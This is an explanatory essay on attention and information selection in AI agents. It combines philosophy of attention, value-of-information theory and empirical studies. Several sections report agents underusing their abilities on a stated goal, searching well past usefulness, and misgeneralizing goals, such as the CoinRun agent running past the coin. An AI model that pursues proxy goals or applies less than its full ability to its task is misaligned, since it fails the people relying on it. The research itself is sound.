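In *Problems for Selection Problems*, Antonia Peacocke (2024) objects that some intentional actions are causally necessitated, and that if nothing else could have happened, the person can't have solved a problem of choosing among possible alternatives. She also sees a vicious regress in Wu's view that carrying out an intention means solving further selection problems about how to do it.

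Carolyn Jennings and Bence Nanay offered examples of action without a Many-Many Problem. Wu replied in *Action always involves attention* (2019) that they had misunderstood his notion of a pure reflex, on which the argument depends. According to Buehler, Wu also allows for an action with one input and one available response, as long as the agent does not have to perform it.

Peacocke's case can actually occur in software. If the program running the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same context leads to the same call every time, and the agent couldn't have called anything else in that context. But a different price in the context might have led to a different call, which is enough for us to ask which information guided the agent. Peacocke's objection is therefore a bigger problem for a general theory of action than for the study of selection in software.

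### One thing or many

In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) would rather stop using "attention" as the name of any particular system. Textbooks use the word for searching for a target, ignoring distractions, doing several tasks at once and staying alert over time, and Hommel and colleagues think it highly unlikely that one set of mechanisms is responsible for all of these.

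They also complain that researchers use the word "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. It is circular to say that a clerk spotted an error because she was paying attention if spotting the error is our only evidence that she was. The division between attention and other processes may also be artificial. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, directs attention or represents intended movements. Yet in experiments, the movement people were planning affected what they noticed. Preparing to grasp helped them detect an object of an odd size, while preparing to point helped them detect one in an odd location.

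Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, agrees that attention is the thing to be explained and that treating it as the explanation causes confusion. Like Hommel and colleagues, he rejects the idea of a single inner mechanism, but they disagree about whether anything unites the many uses of the word. Wu points out that participants in all the standard experiments select a target to perform a task, so the experiments share a structure even if the brain selects targets in many ways.

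Vision scientists still disagree about the concept of attention. At a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Attention: accept, reject, or major revisions?*, Wu defended the concept, while Ruth Rosenholtz described banning the word from her laboratory for a year. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) argues that a loose concept has served research well and that insisting on a single definition can misdirect the field.

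### Three senses of attention in software

The warning about circular explanations applies especially to transformers, because engineers call one transformer component "attention". In the sentence "The agent opened the price list because its attention was on the price", "attention" could mean the attention weights, the information that changed the agent's choice, or the agent's information gathering. Only the second matches Wu's functional definition. The invoice agent can have any one of these without the other two.

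Suppose the agent is choosing its next call, and one attention head puts 0.9 of its weight on the invoice date and 0.1 on the price. The date has the value vector (0.1, 0) and the price has (0, 6). The head's output is then (0.09, 0.6), so the price contributes far more than the date despite having a ninth of the weight. Later layers may not use the date's small contribution, and then changing the date would not change the call.

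The price can also determine the call when the position where the model makes its choice gives it no noticeable weight. An early layer may copy information from "€260" to the last word of the invoice line, and a later layer may copy it from there to the final position. Moving the price from its original position takes some attention weight, but the weights at the final position don't show where the information originally came from. A simple maze agent may have no attention layers, and the position of the exit can still guide it.

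An agent gathering information might open long meeting minutes to read the last page. If the harness cuts that page to save space, the model never receives the text, so it computes no attention weights for it and can't use it to guide its next call.

| Event | Large attention weight | Changes the next choice | Gathers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head gives the invoice date a weight of 0.9, with no effect on the call | Yes | No | No |
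| The price affects the call by way of another word | Not from the final position | Yes | No |
| The agent opens the minutes, but the harness cuts off the page it needs | None on that page | No | Yes |

### Whether attention weights explain a decision

In 2019, researchers in language processing argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied attention layers in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, on tasks such as judging whether a film review was favourable. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much leaving the word out changed the output. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same output.

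Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so their results don't show that a trained model would arrive at such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original outputs with different weights. Those weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler model. On some of the tasks, equal weights for every word did about as well as learned ones, so those tasks were a poor test of what attention weights explain.

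Neither paper is good evidence about current agents, whose models have many layers of attention and many heads in each. The dispute is still instructive because changing the attention weights only shows whether the output depends on them. To learn whether the price guided the agent, we need to change the price in the text.

We could replace €260 with €240, change the total and any mention of €260 in the agent's written thoughts to match, and leave everything else alone. If the probability of opening the old price list falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the price guided the choice. We would have no evidence that the invoice date did if changing it left the probability at 0.8. A plausible substitute is better than a deletion because an invoice with a gap may affect the model simply by being unusual.

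A related intervention can trace how information about the price moves through the model. We run the model on both versions of the invoice, then copy the hidden state at one position from the €240 run into the €260 run. If the call changes as it did when we changed the text, that position carries information about the price. Later experiments on tool definitions have also used interventions inside the model.

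These tests identify what guided an agent, whether or not that guidance served the agent's goal. Wu describes a driver who means to turn left to buy milk at the shop but, out of habit, turns right towards home. Something on the road guided that turn, so he counts it as attention, though a defective kind. An agent's habitual query to the ledger also counts as defective attention.

### Attending as a learned action

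Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that choosing what to process is itself a decision problem. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build advanced AI as a "tool", a system that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Branwen argues that because some information is much more useful than the rest, a system does better if it can choose which parts of its input to work on, how long to compute, what to retrieve from memory and which examples to learn from. The methods that train a system to act in the world can also train it to make these choices. So even a system that only answers questions benefits from some agency, and Branwen expects competition to favour systems that have more of it.

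A learner that chooses its examples can need far fewer of them. In a simple learning problem that Branwen cites, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) if the learner picks them. Suppose an agent has 300 price lists in date order, and knows that the price is €240 in the first and €260 in the last, and that it changed only once. If the agent repeatedly opens the middle list and discards the half that can't contain the change, it will find the change after opening at most nine more lists. If it reads them in order, it will need to open about 150 on average.

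The essay also classes attention mechanisms as actions, "internal to a computation". This part of the argument is less convincing, because computing attention weights doesn't bring new text into the context as opening a file does. The term "action" fits better for networks trained with rewards to look at one region of an image at a time.

Branwen's remark that "it's actions all the way down" uses "action" broadly, for any part of the computation that training can adjust. An action in this sense doesn't require an earlier choice, so the remark doesn't imply the regress in Henry's dilemma, although it sounds similar. On Wu's account, computing the attention weights could at most be a component of the agent's action, whereas opening a file is an action in its own right.

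People also learn where to direct their attention. Wu discusses a study that tracked people's eyes as they searched an X-ray for signs of disease. People without medical training looked at conspicuous but harmless features, while the abnormality seemed to grab the expert radiologist's attention. The expert intended to search for abnormalities but didn't plan each eye movement.

Reward can similarly make the invoice agent more likely to open a price list when two prices differ. It may open the list because it expects to find the cause there, or because a price difference has become a cue to open it. To distinguish the two, we could tell the agent that the price column in the old lists is blank. If it opens files for what they are likely to contain, it should then try the contract or the supplier instead.

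## How a goal determines which information is worth having

If the invoice agent knows that the price column in the old lists is blank, opening one can't change its answer. Decision theory quantifies this idea as the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before.

### The value of information

Suppose the agent has narrowed the possible causes of the €260 price down to two: the supplier billed from an old price list (probability 0.6), or someone in the company agreed to an increase (probability 0.4). The agent has to name one. The right answer is worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

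If the agent answers at once, it should name the old price list, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A document that settled the question would raise this to 10, so perfect information is worth 4. Most documents are less conclusive. Suppose an email thread points to the true cause 80% of the time, whichever cause that is:

| True cause | Thread points to old list | Thread points to increase |
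|---|---|---|
| Old price list | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Agreed increase | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

In each column, the cause that the thread points to is the likelier one, so the agent should go along with the thread. It is then right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. That is worth 8, so the thread adds 2. In general,

VOI = E[ max over a of E[U(a, x) | s] ] − max over a of E[U(a, x)],

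where a is an answer, x is the true cause, s is what the agent learns and U is the payoff.

A thread that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing. If it pointed to the increase, the two causes would become equally likely, and the agent would gain nothing by changing its answer.

Now suppose the accountant only wants to know what the company expected to pay, which the ledger gives as €11,520. The agent is as uncertain about the cause as before, but answering €11,520 has a payoff of 10 whichever cause is true, so the value of learning the cause falls to 0.

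A different goal can also make the same information more valuable. Suppose the accountant does want the cause, and wrongly blaming the supplier has a value of −20. Naming the old price list is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The best immediate answer is the agreed increase, worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so perfect information is worth 10 − 4 = 6.

Free information can't have a negative value for an ideal agent, which can always ignore it. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) credits this result to Howard's work in 1966. The result assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, but language models can perform worse when irrelevant text distracts them.

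### When to stop reading

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives a stopping rule in which an agent keeps acquiring tools as long as the expected gain from the next one, divided by its cost, is at least a fixed threshold. The same rule could apply to documents, but it only compares stopping now with acquiring one more item and then stopping.

Suppose an agent can read three independent email threads, each 80% reliable, with 0.4 deducted from its payoff for each one it reads. Before deductions, the first thread raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8. The second raises it only to 8.32, because it changes the agent's answer only if the first thread pointed to the increase and the second points to the old list. This gain of 0.32 is less than 0.4, so under the rule, the agent stops after one thread. But if it reads all three, it can follow the majority and be right 89.6% of the time, for an expected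 payoff of 8.96. Together, the last two threads add 0.96, which is more than the 0.8 deducted for reading them. The agent does better still if it reads the third thread only when the first two disagree.

Some information is useful only in combination. *Scores Are Not Decisions* covers a case in which an incomplete set of tools is worth nothing for a task, so the next tool has value only if it completes the set. Similarly, the invoice agent may have no use for a contract's price formula or a table of exchange rates unless it has both.

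### Rational inattention

Economists have a theory of how people should choose what to learn when they can process only some of the information available. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people as acting on information that reaches them through a channel of limited capacity. The theory assumes that a person with access to everything on the internet can take in only a small part of it and chooses which part.

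The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of a set of possibilities, −Σ p log p, which is higher when there are more possibilities or when they are closer to equally likely. The agent's initial uncertainty about the two causes is 0.67 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The mutual information between a document and the cause is the average amount by which reading the document reduces this entropy.

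| Document | Mutual information (nats) | Value if the cause matters | Value if only the expected total matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% reliable | 0.19 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% reliable | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The amount of information is the same under both goals. Only its value changes.

Sims set a hard limit on mutual information. In 2015, Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, instead gave each unit a price, λ. Their decision maker can learn anything about the situation, with any degree of precision, and chooses what to learn and how to act so as to maximise

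E[U] − λ I(action; state),

where I is the mutual information between the chosen action and the true state of the world. The formula needs no separate term for what the decision maker observes, because two observations that lead to the same action would be a waste. The invoice agent, for example, has no reason to find out which of two old price lists the supplier used if the answer would be the same.

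Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy has the form

P(i | v) = P⁰(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰(j) exp(vⱼ/λ).

The left-hand side is the probability of choosing action i when the true payoffs are v, and vᵢ is the true payoff of action i. Dividing the payoffs by λ determines how strongly they affect the choice, and the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. P⁰(i) is the probability of choosing action i, averaged over all the states that might be true. It biases the choice towards actions that looked good before any investigation. It is part of the best strategy and depends on the prior beliefs, the payoffs and λ.

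For the original question about the cause of the €260 price, the rule gives:

| λ (payoff per nat) | P⁰ of naming the old list | Chance of being right if it was the old list | Chance of being right if it was the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As λ, the penalty per unit of information, rises, the agent makes most of its errors when the less likely cause is the true one. Above a λ of about 24.7, the agent learns nothing and always names the old list. If two answers have equal payoffs in every state, their exponential factors cancel and the true state doesn't affect the choice between them. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on behaviour as halving λ, so the theory predicts that agents learn more when the stakes are higher.

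What is worth learning also depends on the alternatives. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. A fast bus is worth 1, a slow bus is worth 0, and the train's value is known. If the train is worth at least 1, she gains nothing by learning about the buses. If it is worth 0.5 and exactly one of the buses is fast, she only needs to find out which one. If she knows that the buses are equally fast, she can ignore one of them.

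The exact formula depends on measuring cost by mutual information. This measure suits an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each have the same cost, since the total is then proportional to the expected number of questions. It suits files less well, because an agent that opens a 40-page contract incurs the cost of all 40 pages even if one line would have been enough. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other ways of measuring cost lead to other choice rules. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, point out that random mistakes appear in any model with noisy information, and that most models with costly information predict more responsive choices when stakes are higher. Neither pattern would therefore show that an agent follows this theory in particular.

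*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) connects the choice rule mathematically to transformer attention, since both are forms of softmax. This similarity doesn't show that a transformer trades accuracy against the cost of information, because the softmax is part of the network's design regardless of what the network has learned.

### Value-guided construal

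When planning, an agent may also have to leave out things it already knows. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho and colleagues propose that people plan with a simplified version of the situation, called a construal. The best construal maximises the value of the resulting plan minus a penalty for complexity. The plan's value depends on how well it works in the real situation, including everything the construal left out.

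For a driver planning to overtake a car, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares a construal containing only that car with one that also includes the cars in the passing lane. The simpler construal could lead to a crash, so including the other cars is worth the extra complexity. Including a parked car on a side street would add complexity without improving the plan.

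For the invoice agent, suppose a plan based on the unit price alone is worth 8. Adding the contract terms raises this to 10, and adding the delivery date as well leaves it at 10. If we subtract 1 for each fact in a construal, the three construals are worth 7, 8 and 7, so the agent should plan with the price and the contract terms.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory on people planning routes through mazes. The theory helped explain which obstacles people were aware of and which they could later recall. The study tested only people, and it did not establish how they acquire their strategies for choosing a construal. Comparing every possible construal could take more work than planning with all the facts. A learned agent could avoid this comparison if it had learned during training which facts usually matter for which goals.

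### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as ways of reducing surprise. Under this theory, an agent prefers plans with low expected free energy. Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, split this quantity into two parts, which in simplified form are

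G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − E[ log P(o) ].

Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The probability distribution P(o) represents the agent's preferences by assigning higher probabilities to the observations o that it wants. A plan can score well because it is informative or because it leads to a preferred outcome.

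Collis and colleagues built a simulated agent that moves between two rooms. One contains a vertical tool and the other a horizontal tool, and the agent can combine them. The reward is in one of six surrounding rooms, each of which requires a particular tool or the combination. The agent scores all 256 possible four-step plans by expected free energy, which combines utility and information gain. When the agent had complete knowledge of its world, no plan offered any information gain, so it chose by utility alone and reached every reward in the fewest possible steps. In another case, the plans differed little in utility, and information gain decided between them. The designers wrote the formula for expected free energy into this agent, so the experiment can't show whether other trained agents calculate it too.

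Rational inattention and active inference use nearly the same quantity with opposite signs. Matějka and McKay treat mutual information as a penalty that better choices must offset, whereas expected free energy counts it as a benefit even if it never improves a choice. If the accountant needs only the €11,520 total, a document that settles the cause still adds 0.67 nats to the value of opening it. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) notes that reward is also measured in nats, so the agent can compare the two directly. It would therefore open the document unless doing so reduced reward by more than 0.67 nats.

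*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves that if an agent has no preference among outcomes, and its costs are counted separately, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising information gain. When the agent does have preferences, the two objectives can lead to different actions.

The extra information term has a practical defence. An agent that commits to a fixed sequence of actions can't account for being able to change course after learning something, so it undervalues information. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the term helps make up for this. Reinforcement-learning researchers have often added a similar bonus to the reward to encourage exploration, as *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes.

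Three situations separate the theories:

| Situation | Rational inattention | Value-guided construal | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is unknown but doesn't affect the payoff | Learn nothing about it | Leave it out | Investigate if it is cheap enough |
| All payoffs double | Learn more | Include more detail if it improves the plan | Information gain counts for less relative to utility |
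| The agent is already certain of an irrelevant fact | It costs nothing | Leave it out to keep the plan simple | There is nothing to gain |

The first situation best tests whether an agent's goal controls its information gathering, as in the earlier test where the accountant no longer needs the cause. If the agent kept investigating, it might be following a habit or have a general preference for information. An experimenter could distinguish these by giving it documents it has already read.

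### Measuring blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models gather enough information for a goal in their instructions. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random]).

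R_actual is the agent's score on the task, and R_random is the score from random choices. R_capable is the score the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than chance. Unlike MEG, GD adjusts for what the agent is able to do.

In the information-gathering task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. When there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose an agent measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.35 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75. If its towers averaged 16.8 cm, its GD would be 1, even though the tallest pair averages 17 cm.

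The agent can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm high, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block lowers this error rate to 11%.

To estimate R_capable, Everitt and colleagues had each model find the height of one block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

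They ran eight models in March and April 2025:

- Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest goal-directedness scores, but appeared to fall slightly short of 1 on the tasks that involved measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below its estimated ability.

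Taking fewer measurements can be reasonable, depending on the goal. An agent that has to report a height benefits from every improvement in precision, but one that has to build a tower only needs to know which blocks are tallest. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once, then took three more readings of only each of the two that seemed tallest. It built the best possible tower with ten measurements, and its choice of what to measure roughly followed the value of information. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer measurements would be reasonable if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't.

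### Whether subtask scores reveal capability

GD depends on the assumption that a model uses its abilities almost fully when given only a subtask. If it also makes little effort on the subtask, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its GD too high. Everitt and colleagues argue that a short task requires less goal-directedness than a long one. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure effort on the subtasks independently.

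The opposite error can occur when the larger task requires an ability that none of the subtasks tests, such as deciding when to stop measuring one block and move on to the next. A model without that ability would have a low GD even if it fully used the abilities it had. Everitt and colleagues found that the models almost always understood that they needed to measure first, but on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

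As a further control, Everitt and colleagues tested the effect of context length by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so long contexts don't explain most of the shortfall. But the researchers also told the models when to turn to each block, so trouble organising the work could still have contributed to the shortfall.

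Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action when their only task was to estimate a height, which inflates their average number of measurements on that task. This repetition can't easily explain why models also built worse towers than their measured skill allowed.

A model may also have other goals. Companies train models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could conflict with precise measurement. In terms of rational inattention, each measurement would then carry a penalty that isn't in the instructions. Stopping early could best serve the model's combined goals, but GD measures only how well the model serves the goal in its instructions.

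### Stopping in newer agents

The models in the blocks experiments are now out of date, and some newer agents have the opposite problem. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep searching a source after it has stopped working. The agents answered questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and could take up to eight actions, which included searching, looking up words and answering. In some runs, the experimenters replaced every result with an unrelated paragraph. In others, the source recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at the first bad result was also a poor strategy.

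In a test of seven agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the agents called 97–100% of a failing source's results useless when asked in a separate copy of the conversation. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on its own in 1 of 284 cases, but it was right in 114 when the harness made it answer at that point.

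Some of this searching may have been reasonable, since the basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues added both facts, the three smallest models answered much more often, but usually with their last action. With a limit of 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth and did no better. If searching carries no penalty, waiting isn't clearly a mistake, because an agent that is sure to answer at the end loses nothing by searching again.

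A stated price is a better test of whether agents weigh the value of information. In another version, each call cost 0.05 and a correct answer was worth 1, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. To see whether the evidence affected when agents stopped, the experimenters compared decisions at the same step. They measured how often an agent answered when it had judged every result useless, then subtracted how often it answered when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. A positive difference means that a run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop.

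| Model | Basic prompt | Limit stated | Limit and price stated | Harness forces an answer after five useless results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

A negative number can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful has a good reason to answer. The last column is positive by design. The price led only Qwen3-32B to base its decision to stop partly on the evidence. It led Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer almost every question regardless of what it had found. The smaller models kept searching until the limit, so the price in the prompt had little of the effect that λ has in the theory.

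Only Claude Sonnet 5's stopping partly followed the evidence without help, with a difference of +0.12 on a related measure. It still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where it judged five results in a row useless. Forcing the agent to answer raised its success with a failing source from 0.40 to 0.51. These figures come from only 100 questions, and the failures were artificial and mostly easy to recognise.

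More reasoning didn't solve the problem. When the source was failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

Other researchers put the calculation into the agent's design. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent ask the user a question only when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for an answer while it waits for a busy human. Another search is worthwhile if its cost is less than

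q(k) × (η + w/a).

Here q(k) is the chance of success after k failures, η is the fee for the human's answer, w is the cost of waiting one period and a is the chance that the human is available in any period. With a fee of 2, a waiting cost of 0.5 and a 25% chance of availability, a successful search saves 2 + 0.5/0.25 = 4. If a search costs 0.5, the agent should keep searching until q(k) falls below 1/8.

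Deciding whether to search also uses tokens. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tested a method in which the model answers a question twice without searching, and searches only if the two answers disagree. The answers agreed 65% of the time. Compared with always searching, this saved 3,451 tokens per question, but producing the two answers used 2,210 of them. The success rate also fell by 1.87 percentage points, and at one of the token prices in the benchmark, the method was worse overall than always searching.

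Training may teach an agent to judge for itself which information is worth having. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which an agent pays to inspect up to 14 options and then picks one. Before training, the model found the best option, worth 93.29, early on but still inspected all 14 for a total of 134, a net loss of 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and picked the same option for a net gain of 66.29. In a different task, the trained model gathered more information than the original. It inspected all eight items before planning, while the original committed too early and ran short of money. These are selected examples, but training that only made the agent more frugal or more curious would not have produced both changes.

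## What trained agents attend to, and what distracts them

An agent can gather enough information and still respond to the wrong part of it. In training, many features of a situation tend to correlate with the reward, and the reward alone doesn't determine which ones the agent will rely on. Researchers first examined this in agents that play simple video games, because they could move one feature without changing the rest of the game.

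### Coins, corners and cheese

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an attention layer into agents that play Atari games. At each step, the agent queries the screen and receives only a weighted summary of it. Plotting the weights over the screen shows roughly where the summary comes from. The agents developed a handful of similar strategies across different games, and learned to query separately for what an object was and where it was. Because the agent receives only this narrow summary, the weights are more informative than those in a large language model, but they don't show what the agent is trying to achieve by watching a particular enemy.

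In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play games, then changed the games. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers had to move the coin to find out which the agent had learned. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. After training in mazes with few keys and many chests, it kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use.

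Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal activity of a similar agent. It was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels in the network, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the cheese's position. Raising the numbers at another square made the agent more likely to go there, even though the cheese hadn't moved. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the agent largely ignored the cheese. They could only partly control the agent, because the network represented the cheese's location in several places, but the results are direct evidence that the agent used this information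 to choose its moves.

### A key with no door

Language models also bring associations from their training to a task. Arghal and colleagues looked for such associations in the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, where the model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could see the whole grid, so it didn't need to explore. They generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

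The agent chose a best available move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Obstacles mattered more, lowering the rate from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest route, and none produced a statistically significant change in behaviour. This is some evidence that the agent responds to the layout and not to incidental features of the picture. However, a preference for moving right would help in one grid and hurt in its mirror image, so its effects could cancel out across a varied set of grids.

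Next, they added a key and, in some runs, a locked door. When the door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of all its moves, 97.2% were among the best available. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, so about one move in 50 was a detour towards it. Some of these detours would happen by chance, since about half of all random moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square.

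In a third grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. Picking up the key did not lengthen the path, so this result shows a preference but not a mistake. The agent reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%), but with 100 pairs of runs, that gap could be due to chance.

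Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The prompt also explained what the key symbol meant, which may have made the key seem relevant. The behavior of the agent that hoarded keys for its chests is easier to explain, because collecting keys had led to reward in its own training.

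The agent also neglected useful information. In an informal trial, the researchers hid most of the grid until the agent came close. GPT-OSS-20B then walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. In their written reasoning, the models focused on the current position and rarely mentioned earlier moves, even though the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B its full move history and also tried including its past reasoning.

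### Reading the grid from inside the model

Arghal and colleagues used probes to test what GPT-OSS-20B represented. Each probe received one of the model's hidden states from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The resulting map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal. But in the largest grids, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

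A second probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on hidden states from just before the model wrote out its reasoning and from just after it:

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |

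Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. The second figure is easy to beat because routes often run straight, so a probe could do better by repeating one direction. Arghal and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift during reasoning from the surroundings and the longer plan to the next move. It may also arise because the model usually decides its next move in writing as it reasons. The last hidden state then needs to carry little else, and the grid is still in the context if a later step needs it.

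The decoded map could help explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers see this as evidence that the agent often pursued the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few obstacles and 37.4% in mazes. With few obstacles, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many moves will match even a wrong map by chance. The map accounted for more of the moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra position also makes a match by chance more likely.

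These results don't establish that the model uses the map the probe found. In a preliminary test, the researchers copied hidden states between runs in which the agent or the goal was in different places. This changed the model's choice only when they copied all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Copying a single layer at the kind of position where the probe had read the map had no effect. In the cheese-seeking network, by contrast, changing the representation of the cheese redirected the agent.

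### When words compete with colours

The useless key competed only weakly with the agent's goal. The Stroop task, a test from the 1930s, sets up a much stronger conflict. People see colour words printed in mismatched ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that the mismatch slows them down, but they can remain accurate through long lists.

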